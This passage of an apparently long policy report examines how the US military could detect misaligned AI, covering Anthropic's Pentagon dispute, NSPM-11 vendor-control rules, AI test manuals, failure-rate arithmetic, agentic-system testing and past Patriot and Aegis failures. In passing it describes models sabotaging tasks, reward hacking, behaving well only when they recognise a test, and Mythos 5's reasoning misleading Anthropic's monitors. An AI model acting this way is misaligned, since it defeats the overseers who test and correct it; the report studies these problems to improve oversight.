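The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court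 reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job. Neither ruling decided whether Claude was fit for the uses in dispute.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant the rehearing because it had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 law, but the California judgment rejects the other designation and the wider ban.

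The dispute may make other suppliers less candid about their models' weaknesses, which would make misalignment harder to detect. They have seen what happened to a company that doubted its model was ready for some military tasks, said so and would not give way. The Department could fairly answer that it objected to the refusal, not the warning. But Lin found that the punishment was largely for speaking publicly, and 38 employees of AI companies told her court that it would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

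### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and published some of the terms. The Department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. An amendment in early March also ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

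The two companies' limits on weapons sound similar, but OpenAI's depends partly on Directive 3000.09, which the Department can rewrite. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold whatever the Department's policy was. OpenAI's version therefore gives the government more say in a dispute about whose intentions count.

For catching misalignment, though, OpenAI's technical terms matter more than the limits on use. The company said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety software, including classifiers it could update, and that staff with security clearances would stay involved. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI's staff have a chance to notice misbehaviour in classified use, whereas Anthropic could not even see Claude Gov's risk scores. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". The published extracts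 of OpenAI's agreement don't settle the dispute, because they don't specify what the cleared staff can see or what happens when a classifier raises an alarm.

### Who may change a fielded model

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 2026, turned one of the Department's complaints against Anthropic into general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". One of the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz describes this as a ban on "kill switches", with termination of the contract as the backstop.

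It is unclear whether the phrase about approval applies only to modifications. If it does, a vendor could not hold the power to switch a system off, even with permission. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, applies the prior-approval requirement to disabling and degrading as well. Under that reading, the Department could authorise a vendor in advance to stop a model in defined emergencies.

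The rule benefits users because a unit that relies on a model to sort incoming reports should not lose it when a company changes its mind or revises its terms. It also helps testers. If nobody can quietly replace the model, the version in the field is the one they examined, and they can try to reproduce any strange behaviour that users report. Commercial customers don't have this assurance when their provider updates a chatbot without notice.

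But the rule slows down the people most likely to know what has gone wrong. Suppose a developer discovers that a model it supplies to both companies and the armed forces sabotages certain tasks. It can withdraw the commercial version within hours, but to withdraw the military version it has to persuade an official, who may be unable to judge the evidence quickly and will not want to interrupt an operation. Repairing Claude Gov takes longer still, because the developer must train a replacement model rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the Department then has to test and approve the replacement.

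NSPM-11 does not forbid a developer from monitoring how its model behaves. Letting a cleared employee read logs but change nothing would be consistent with it. Anthropic could not see prompts or risk scores because of how the Department hosted Claude Gov before the memorandum existed. Classifiers are harder to reconcile with the memorandum. OpenAI's can presumably block requests, which looks like a capability to prevent use, so the company and the Department may need to agree on which blocks the government has approved. It is unclear whether they have.

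The published memorandum also does not require a vendor to report misbehaviour that it finds in the commercial version of a model, or the Department to pass on what its own users find. Such a duty would offset much of the harm. The memorandum does direct agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons that include testing and evaluation. The Department could therefore keep examining a model from a supplier it had otherwise dropped.

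A contract could leave the government to decide when to stop or replace a model, while requiring the vendor to report serious faults within a fixed time and a named official to respond. This would still protect users from interference by the vendor, and what the developer knows would reach someone with authority.

### Who could enforce a test for misalignment

A commercial developer has many customers, and most of them can leave, so it has a strong reason to fix faults they notice. More than a hundred worried business customers contacted Anthropic after the supply-chain designation, which suggests how quickly concern about a supplier's standing spreads. But customers can't respond to faults they don't see. Those who buy access to a model over the internet cannot inspect its training, and they may be pleased with a model that cheats convincingly. If a single customer demanded an alignment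 test, the developer would usually send the system card instead of running one.

The Department's bargaining power depends on what it is buying. For a purpose-built recogniser, it may be the only customer, or one of a few allied governments, so it can insist that the purchase include the training data. It has the most bargaining power before it commits to a product. According to GAO, the Army rejected one proposal for the XM-30's targeting software that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million annually across the fleet. Refusing would have been much harder if the Army had already built its vehicles around the software.

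The Department is one large customer among many for frontier models. A contract capped at $200 million is small compared with what these companies earn elsewhere, and a developer could decide that it isn't worth opening its training records. The Department has unusual means of pressure, which it has used on Anthropic, but threats are a poor way to get honest information about a model's faults. Competition between suppliers works better. Hegseth used that competition to seek looser terms of use when he told Amodei that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he could use it in the same way to get access for testers.

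The Department is better placed than any ordinary customer to enforce a test for misalignment. It can write the test into a contract, keep the test data from the vendor, withhold approval from a model that fails, and let cleared evaluators examine classified use that no commercial evaluator would see. A developer can test its own model better because it has the training history, but it also decides whether a bad result delays the release.

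So far the Department has mostly used its bargaining power for other things. The January strategy's two primary criteria for buying models are delivery within 30 days and benchmarks for "model objectivity", which the CDAO had 90 days to write. The benchmarks are meant to exclude models whose developers have given them an ideological slant, so they require suppliers to pass a test of what training has taught their models. Tests for reward hacking or disobedience would be harder to design, but the Department could make them a condition of purchase in the same way.

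## What military test and evaluation can show

If the Department made a misalignment test a condition of purchase, it would already have people who could run one. Military testers work in two stages. In developmental testing, they look for faults and check the system against its specifications while engineers are still building it. In operational testing, the people who will use the system try it in realistic conditions so that testers can judge whether it works in the field.

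The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational tests of AI, and the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on the developmental tests that come earlier. Both appeared to be current in mid-2026. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* page listed the manual in July with no changes since its issue, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* still listed the guidebook in June.

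The two documents cover less than their titles suggest. The manual focuses on supervised learning and does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI", which the Department intends to add once it has mature ways of testing them. The guidebook leaves generative AI and much of reinforcement learning to later editions, and describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy". The manual's detailed procedures therefore apply to a radar recogniser, but not to ChatGPT Mil or to a program that learned to dogfight in a simulator.

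### Following a recogniser through the tests

The manual covers systems like the gravel recogniser. Its developer would start by writing a data card, which records where the training images came from, why they were collected and their known limits. A similar model card describes the recogniser. Under the manual, testers should also get the training data and help write contracts that give them access to the developer's computing environment, the trained parameters and the training settings. Until recently, outside evaluators of commercial models seldom got anything like this access.

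Developmental testers with that access could find the fault before running any trials. The guidebook advises them to check whether the data cover the whole intended mission and whether the labels cover every feature that matters. The manual suggests comparing the combinations of features in a dataset with those in the operational environment, which would reveal that no tank stood on grass. But this comparison works only if someone has labelled the ground, because a dataset labelled only by vehicle type will look complete.

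Testers should also check what the developer is trying to maximise. The guidebook's example is a hypothetical detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards the developer for catching attacks, training will heavily penalise missed ones, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. It would then be aligned with the developer's incentives but not with the commander's needs. The guidebook suggests training several trial versions with different penalties for missed attacks and false alarms, to show the possible trade-offs.

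Conventional test plans are poorly suited to finding the worst failures. Testers usually choose a spread of conditions, such as different ranges and viewing angles, and estimate performance between them. This works for aircraft because their performance mostly changes smoothly, and engineers can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. No comparable theory predicts where a neural network's performance will change abruptly. The guidebook cautions that standard plans therefore make learned systems look more predictable than they are. It recommends also searching for failures, using each result to choose the next test. For systems trained by reinforcement learning, it makes detecting reward hacking a key part of developmental testing.

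Operational testers use data that the developer has never seen. The manual describes four sets: one for training, one for tuning, one that developers and testers share, and an independent set that testers withhold. The independent set must share no examples with the others, represent real operations and include conditions unlike those in training, and it should grow over time. This separation is an advantage of the military system, because commercial developers mostly design and grade their own tests, although outside evaluators now run some of them.

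The gravel recogniser would probably fail on the independent set, which draws on existing material such as defence planning scenarios that presumably put tanks on more than one kind of ground. Testers would then have the training images to help explain the failure, and could blank out the vehicles as Shaya did. But if the scenarios all came from the same desert range, the recogniser would pass again.

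Testers also assess whether human operators can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and react in time. Separate live-fire tests, which examine how well a system survives attack, must include attempts to poison its data or trick it into giving wrong answers.

Testing continues after the recogniser enters service. Its programme manager must have a plan for monitoring it and must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers should watch for drift, meaning a change in the incoming data, and support ways to return to an earlier version if problems appear. They must also specify what testing each retrained version needs. This matters because, as the manual notes, two training runs on the same data can produce different models. A retrained recogniser might stop relying on gravel or pick up another shortcut. However, the Barrier Removal Board could waive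 many of these rules.

### What 300 clean trials show

If the recogniser passes every trial, and the trials are independent and resemble real use, testers can calculate how high its failure rate could still be. A system that fails in a share p of cases has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n trials in a row. Testers usually find the p at which this probability is 5% and rule out any higher failure rate with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

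Now suppose that a share q of real cases differs from the trials in a way the system responds to, such as the ground under the vehicle, and that the system fails in a share f of those cases. Its true failure rate is:

(1 − q)p + qf

If p is 1%, q is 20% and f is 30%, all hypothetical figures, the true rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%, almost seven times the limit the trials seemed to establish.

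More trials of the same kind would help little, because they reduce only p. After 3,000 trials without a failure, p would be at most 0.1%, but the true rate could still be 6.08%. Even after a million such trials, it could still be 6%. But nine trials of the missing kind would have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure.

Testers who don't know what is missing could draw trials at random from real use. In this example, they would need only 43 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. This is a strong argument for monitoring systems in service, if somebody can recognise a failure. An operator who accepts the label "tank" and never visits the site will not know if the label was wrong.

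The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 images come from ten flights over one field, they may count as closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 26%.

Trials without failures are therefore better evidence against random mistakes than against a wrong objective. Random mistakes will appear in any large enough sample, but a wrong objective causes failures only where it conflicts with the intended one, and the trials may have left out those cases. The problem may be worse for a frontier model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. In the extreme case, q is 100% and the trials provide no evidence about f.

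### Why agents are harder to test

AI agents may change between one test and the next, whereas a recogniser usually stays the same unless someone retrains it. In June 2026 the Department launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked how far existing methods could support such promises in command and control, the work of directing forces, from setting a commander's aims to adjusting plans as events unfold.

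The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, extracted 240 testing practices, and worked out what each assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists in military testing, procurement, policy and frontier AI.

They organise their analysis around the assurance case, which has three parts: claims about a system, evidence for them, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. For agents, they find the argument is the weak part, because testers may run a test properly and report it accurately, but the system in the field may no longer behave like the one tested.

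The review identifies eight assumptions in four groups.

| Group | What established tests assume | How agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | An agent works out new sequences of actions as it goes |
| Specifiability | Testers know what inputs the system will receive | An agent chooses which sources to consult |
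| Specifiability | The connected tools and platforms are known before deployment | An agent may gain tools and subagents later |
| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one process | An early difference affects every later step |
| Stability | Results remain valid until someone declares a change | An agent's memory can alter its behaviour while the software stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | An agent sets subgoals and reorders priorities |
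| Composability | Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents pass one another instructions and results that no tester has seen |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to step in | Agents act quickly, change over time and delegate work |

The assumption of a fixed objective is the one most directly relevant to misalignment. If an agent moves a convoy down its list of priorities, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misread the commander's intent, and the new list looks the same in both cases. Richard and colleagues found several proposed measures of goal drift but no standard one, so testers lack an agreed way to tell initiative from disobedience.

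A military buyer that tests models separately can also miss unsafe output that an attacker could get by combining them. In an experiment that the review cites, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by using two models together, although each complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone.

### An agent on the night watch

In one of the review's examples, an agent for a group of warships combines reports from radar, aircraft, submarines and allies into a shared picture of the sea. When it detects a gap, it requests more information from a particular platform. It also retains what it has learned, so an officer coming on watch has an up-to-date picture.

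In a hypothetical failure, the agent tracks an unidentified vessel overnight, infers from its speed and course that it is a fishing boat, and stores that conclusion with the radar data. The officer who takes over at dawn sees the vessel labeled a fishing boat, with no sign that this was an inference. The agent also treats the vessel as identified, so it stops asking aircraft to look at it.

Before deployment, testers might have claimed that the agent identified at least 95% of vessels correctly, based on hundreds of successful trials that all began with an empty memory. Those trials no longer support that claim for the dawn watch, because the agent is now relying on a night's worth of its own conclusions. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing triggers a retest, and the official records still show the approved version. Clearing the memory at each change of watch would restore the test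 conditions, but it would also remove the continuity that makes the agent useful.

Testers might still be able to defend a narrower claim, that the agent's identifications stay within measured limits when it does nothing but maintain this picture, and only for a set number of hours after its last check. They would run the agent repeatedly with memories of different ages, some containing deliberate errors. The agent would have to record each item's source and whether the item was an observation or an inference.

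Once the agent is in service, testers could run a frozen copy of the approved version on a sample of the same reports. If the two began to give different answers, testers would know that accumulated memory was affecting the working agent's behaviour. A named officer would then decide whether to renew the approval, correct the memory or stop using the agent. Correcting the entry for the fishing boat might not be enough, because the agent could already have copied it into summaries or passed it to other agents.

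Richard and colleagues think several narrow claims of this kind can be supported if the methods mature. Testers could show that an agent is suitable for one bounded mission, that they can recognise unsafe steps even when the final answer looks right, that software blocks certain actions before they take effect, and that variation between runs stays within known limits. The published methods do not support a broad claim that the whole system will behave as intended.

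Even the narrow claims have gaps, because AI judges can review long records of an agent's steps but are easy to mislead. In one study, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. Mythos 5's reasoning similarly misled some of Anthropic's monitors.

The problems described in the review are mostly inferred from the properties of agents, and the review includes no tests of military systems. Classified programmes may already use better methods than the published ones. The review also postpones a full assessment of human supervision, on which many of the official assurances depend.

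Commercial agents raise the same difficulties, but their developers have far more behaviour to study. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of transcripts for signs of another break-in. A naval task group changes watch only a few times a day, so a rare fault could take years to show up in its records.

### Safety thresholds and bounded uses

Some safety researchers doubt that general-purpose models belong in critical military systems at all. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, make this case in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). They point out that defence and other safety-critical systems already have risk thresholds, which grew out of early analyses of nuclear systems. They argue that general-purpose models should have to meet the same thresholds and cannot. They also accuse AI companies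 and AI safety organisations of replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones, and of using fears of an arms race to justify lower standards.

The number of failure-free trials needed to show that a failure is rare gives their argument some support. Civil aviation authorities generally expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to show this by testing alone. Instead, they analyse the design and limit what any one fault can do. Nobody can yet analyse a frontier model's parameters in the same way.

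The usual reply is that armed forces can test a model for a bounded use. A chatbot that drafts logistics reports doesn't need a billion-hour guarantee. If an officer checks every draft, an error rate of 1% may be tolerable, and 300 trials on representative reports without an error would be reasonable evidence that the rate is no higher than that. Richard and colleagues borrow a similar approach from automated driving, where developers declare the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may operate and then test it across that range. They acknowledge that war is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the declared range.

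Engineers can also limit the damage from a model they do not fully trust. The Department of Defense guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor watches the main model and switches to a simpler, more dependable system when necessary. Testers then have to show that the monitor detects problems and switches in time, and that the backup can do the job. This would be difficult with the gravel recogniser. A monitor might check whether an image was unlike those used in training, but the training images would already include both trucks and gravel, and only their combination would be new.

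The reply is persuasive for office work in which people can easily catch mistakes. It is much weaker for a system that selects targets, where the tolerable failure rate may be far too low to demonstrate with any affordable number of trials. The reply also depends on users staying within the bounds. A chatbot that passed its tests on logistics reports may still answer a question about targeting unless software or supervision prevents it.

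### The office that checks the testers

Programme offices have an interest in favourable results, so Congress created an independent testing office, DOT&E, in 1983, with the Senate voting 91 to 5 in favour. According to a letter from lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), the scandals behind the decision included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which had failed tests. DOT&E's director reports directly to the defence secretary and Congress. If an annual report is classified or otherwise restricted, the law also requires a public version. The office decides whether to allow exceptions to the AI testing manual for programmes on its oversight list.

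Commercial AI developers have no equivalent of DOT&E. METR and Apollo Research work inside companies by agreement, and no statute gives them a permanent right of access. DOT&E exists by law and doesn't need a programme manager's consent, although the defence secretary has considerable influence over its staff and budget, as became clear in 2025.

That May, Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut DOT&E's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. The office had filled 106 of the original posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

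In his memorandum, Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that he expected to save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said that the Department meant to accept more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in operations. This argument has some merit, since troops can also die while waiting for equipment that is stuck in testing. But the lawmakers complained in August 2026 that the Department had still not given them any analysis to support the cuts. Another letter from the Office of Senator Warren cites press reports for the allegation, still unproven, that the cuts were retaliation for DOT&E's decision to oversee Golden Dome, the administration's missile defence programme.

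DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some of the fall came from programmes finishing testing, merging or ending, rather than from the cuts. But staff responsible for individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and had less workspace that was secure enough for classified material.

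Coverage was thinnest on the middle-tier route. DOT&E received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand its oversight there. By February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Staff feared that the services might use the route to avoid operational testing. Other offices may have tested the remaining programmes, but without DOT&E oversight.

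The reorganisation could affect AI testing in particular, because it abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although it also created new units for cyber and space. DOT&E wrote the AI testing manual and still has to add procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning. It may struggle to do this while checking 173 programmes with about a third of its former posts.

GAO found an increased risk that weapons with undocumented faults would reach troops, but it did not confirm that any had. The lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring because fewer people are looking for them.

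The public can also see less of DOT&E's work. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed the links to its unclassified annual reports from its website. The Department said this was to strengthen operational security. The files were still online on 17 August, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that has posted its own links to them. Engineers on other programmes, as well as campaigners, could use such reports to learn which faults to look for.

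Testers also often arrive too late, a problem that more staff would not fix. In December 2025 GAO reported that, for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending, the Department's testing policies largely failed to require early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and regular feedback from users. Policies for software and urgent purchases were better. The Department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. In August 2026 the lawmakers wrote that it had yet to address any of them.

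Late testing is a particular problem for AI, because a system acquires its objective during training. The Department's guidebook recommends involving testers from the start, but programme managers can ignore it. A tester who sees the gravel recogniser's images before training can ask for some of tanks on grass. Testing at the final trials may also reveal the fault, but the contractor will then have to collect new images, retrain the recogniser and test it again, with a delivery date approaching.

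## What past defence software failures show about detection

Long before armed forces used neural networks, they were discovering faults too late. Three of the best-documented cases involve air defence. The cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, a Patriot battery failed to engage an incoming missile in 1991, and Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, is a commercial comparison.

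None of these cases involved misalignment, because people wrote the rules that the software followed and no system had learned its own objective. They therefore provide little evidence about how trained models fail, but they show how institutions find and fix faults, so they are a fair test of the five conditions for detection.

### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

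The computer counted time in tenths of a second and had to convert the count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. One tenth has no exact binary form. It runs on forever as 0.000110011001100..., much as a third does in decimals. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest and lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks:

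3,600,000 × 0.000000095 s ≈ 0.34 s

After first detecting a missile, a Patriot system searches for it again only within a small predicted area called the range gate. If the prediction is far enough off, the missile falls outside the gate and the system ignores it.

Published figures for the error differ because writers multiply the same 0.34 seconds by different missile speeds. GAO's table gives 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. The report's text gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second), which makes the error about 575 metres. The battery would have missed the Scud either way. Israeli data showed that the gate shifted by 20% after eight hours, and a Patriot stops tracking a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, after about 20 hours. At that rate, the shift after 100 hours was about 250%.

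The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft, with batteries that would move often and run for only a few hours in each place. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in one position and ran for days. The Army carried out an endurance test only after the war had exposed the problem.

The first measurements came from Israel, where commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. US commanders also had portable recorders but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the Israeli data on 11 February. Its officials thought the case was unusual because they assumed other users didn't run their systems for eight hours at a time. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

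On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and said that new software was on its way, but it didn't say how long was too long. Officials had not calculated the 20-hour limit from the Israeli data, although this takes one line of arithmetic. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, so an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the batteries working until the new software arrived.

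GAO reported that the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but nobody installed it in the battery's computer until after the attack. Both accounts could be right if the tape carrying the software took two days to travel within the country. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

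Most of the conditions for detection were met at Dhahran. The engineers had data, a reason to look at it, and the ability to repair the software, and they wrote the correction within five days. The Israeli users had kept the engineers well informed, but what the engineers learned was poorly communicated to the American crews. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. The vague warning suggests that the project office was also poorly informed, since it did not know how long its own batteries were running.

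### Patriots in Iraq, 2003

Patriots did much better against missiles in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. But they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On the night of 22 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired in self-defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found several contributing factors.

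The Patriot's classification rules were too broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and a descending Tornado fitted the description. Like the gravel recogniser, the Patriot relied on features that a harmless object could share. Unlike with the recogniser, investigators could read the Patriot's rules and see why the Tornado matched them.

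Identification equipment should have prevented the mistake. A Patriot can send an aircraft a coded radio signal, to which a friendly aircraft replies automatically. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not trigger a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had also not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Without it, the crew had poor information about the aircraft around them and may have found the codes harder to get.

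The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how well the system suited its operators, puts the time at less than ten seconds. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

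American investigators focused more on the aircraft. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence. Their account is consistent with the British findings, but an engineer who read only the American statement would have had no reason to examine the classification rules.

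On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado contributed to the accident. Commanders had put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing, but had left the computers in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced the track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the computers were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead.

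According to a news report held by the AI Incident Database, Central Command's public summary says the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The two accounts imply different repairs. If the computer misclassified a real aircraft, engineers should look at the classification rules. If it reported a missile that did not exist, they should look at the radar interference and at what "ready" means in automatic mode.

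The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, examined the Patriot's performance in the war and found that the main identification system had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had mustered the support to fix it. Ding adds that pilots had been afraid to fly near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to them. People who used the system or flew near it therefore knew about the problem before the war.

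The panel also found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not this war, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots engaged nine missiles. A computer that recognised every missile and mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile would have raised nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong about four times out of five. The same computer would get an excellent score on a test with equal numbers of missiles and friendly aircraft.

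Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 60,000 friendly flights without a mistake to rule out a rate that high. They could hardly fly that many on a test range, although they could simulate them.

According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had already revealed misclassification before the war, so better tests would not have been enough. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and the findings never reached the crews' training. Specialists who noticed operators struggling were told that training would solve it later, but mostly it did not. Hawley had warned about relying on automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and an Army investigator told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened. Hawley is not a neutral judge of his own foresight, but the Defense Science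 Board reached similar conclusions about over-trust.

The armed forces restricted the Patriot system quickly but were slow to fix it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriots from firing without its specific permission, and no Patriot launched another missile in that war. The Army then revised the software and had crews train on it from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. In the test that followed, shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". According to Hawley, the request to release the software barely addressed these problems. By 2017 crews were learning how to question the computer's classifications, but similar incidents still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

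### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988 when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the Navy's most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles. Its crew mistook the airliner, which was climbing, for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. He called the crew's misreading of the altitude the most puzzling mistake, and the investigators couldn't fully explain it.

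The display may be part of the explanation, because it showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. Operators had to compare successive readings, sometimes in their heads, while the ship was in combat. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had argued for an indicator to show the change. He told Ding that he ended up screaming at his boss about it. RCA's developers worked from a written specification, which Jaffe recalled the Navy reviewing in one meeting of a few hours.

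The misreading may also have come from a change in the airliner's track number. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, explains in *The Fog of War* that Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then matched it with another ship's track and switched to that ship's number, 4131. It gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier. When the captain asked about 4474, he received a correct report about the jet instead of the airliner. Ding treats this account as plausible but not settled. If it is right, Aegis contributed to the misreading by changing the number the crew used for the airliner, even though it had measured both aircraft correctly.

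Testing the machine alone would probably not have revealed either problem. Engineers who compared the radar's measurements with the true positions of aircraft would have passed Aegis, because the measurements were accurate. A test with two ships could have shown the computer reassigning a number, but testers might have thought the software was working normally. To see the danger, they had to put a tired, busy crew in front of the displays, include civilian flights, and check whether the captain reached the right conclusion.

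The Navy's sea trials fell well short of this. According to Ding, threats came from a predictable area, and crews could tell that a test was about to begin when other aircraft left. The crews therefore had something like evaluation awareness, which made their scores less reliable. Three weeks after the disaster, GAO published a long list of further limitations in the testing of Aegis. It had conducted its interviews before the disaster, so hindsight had less influence on its findings.

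Even a perfect display might not have saved the airliner. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude report alone decided the captain's choice, because the aircraft was approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings. But the commander of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox writes that the commander did not share this judgment because he assumed the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information. Because he trusted Aegis, the Vincennes did not receive a warning that might have changed the outcome.

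The Navy published its findings about seven weeks later. They corrected much of what Crowe had first told the public, including his statements that the aircraft was diving and outside its air corridor (Los Angeles Times, *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*). The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

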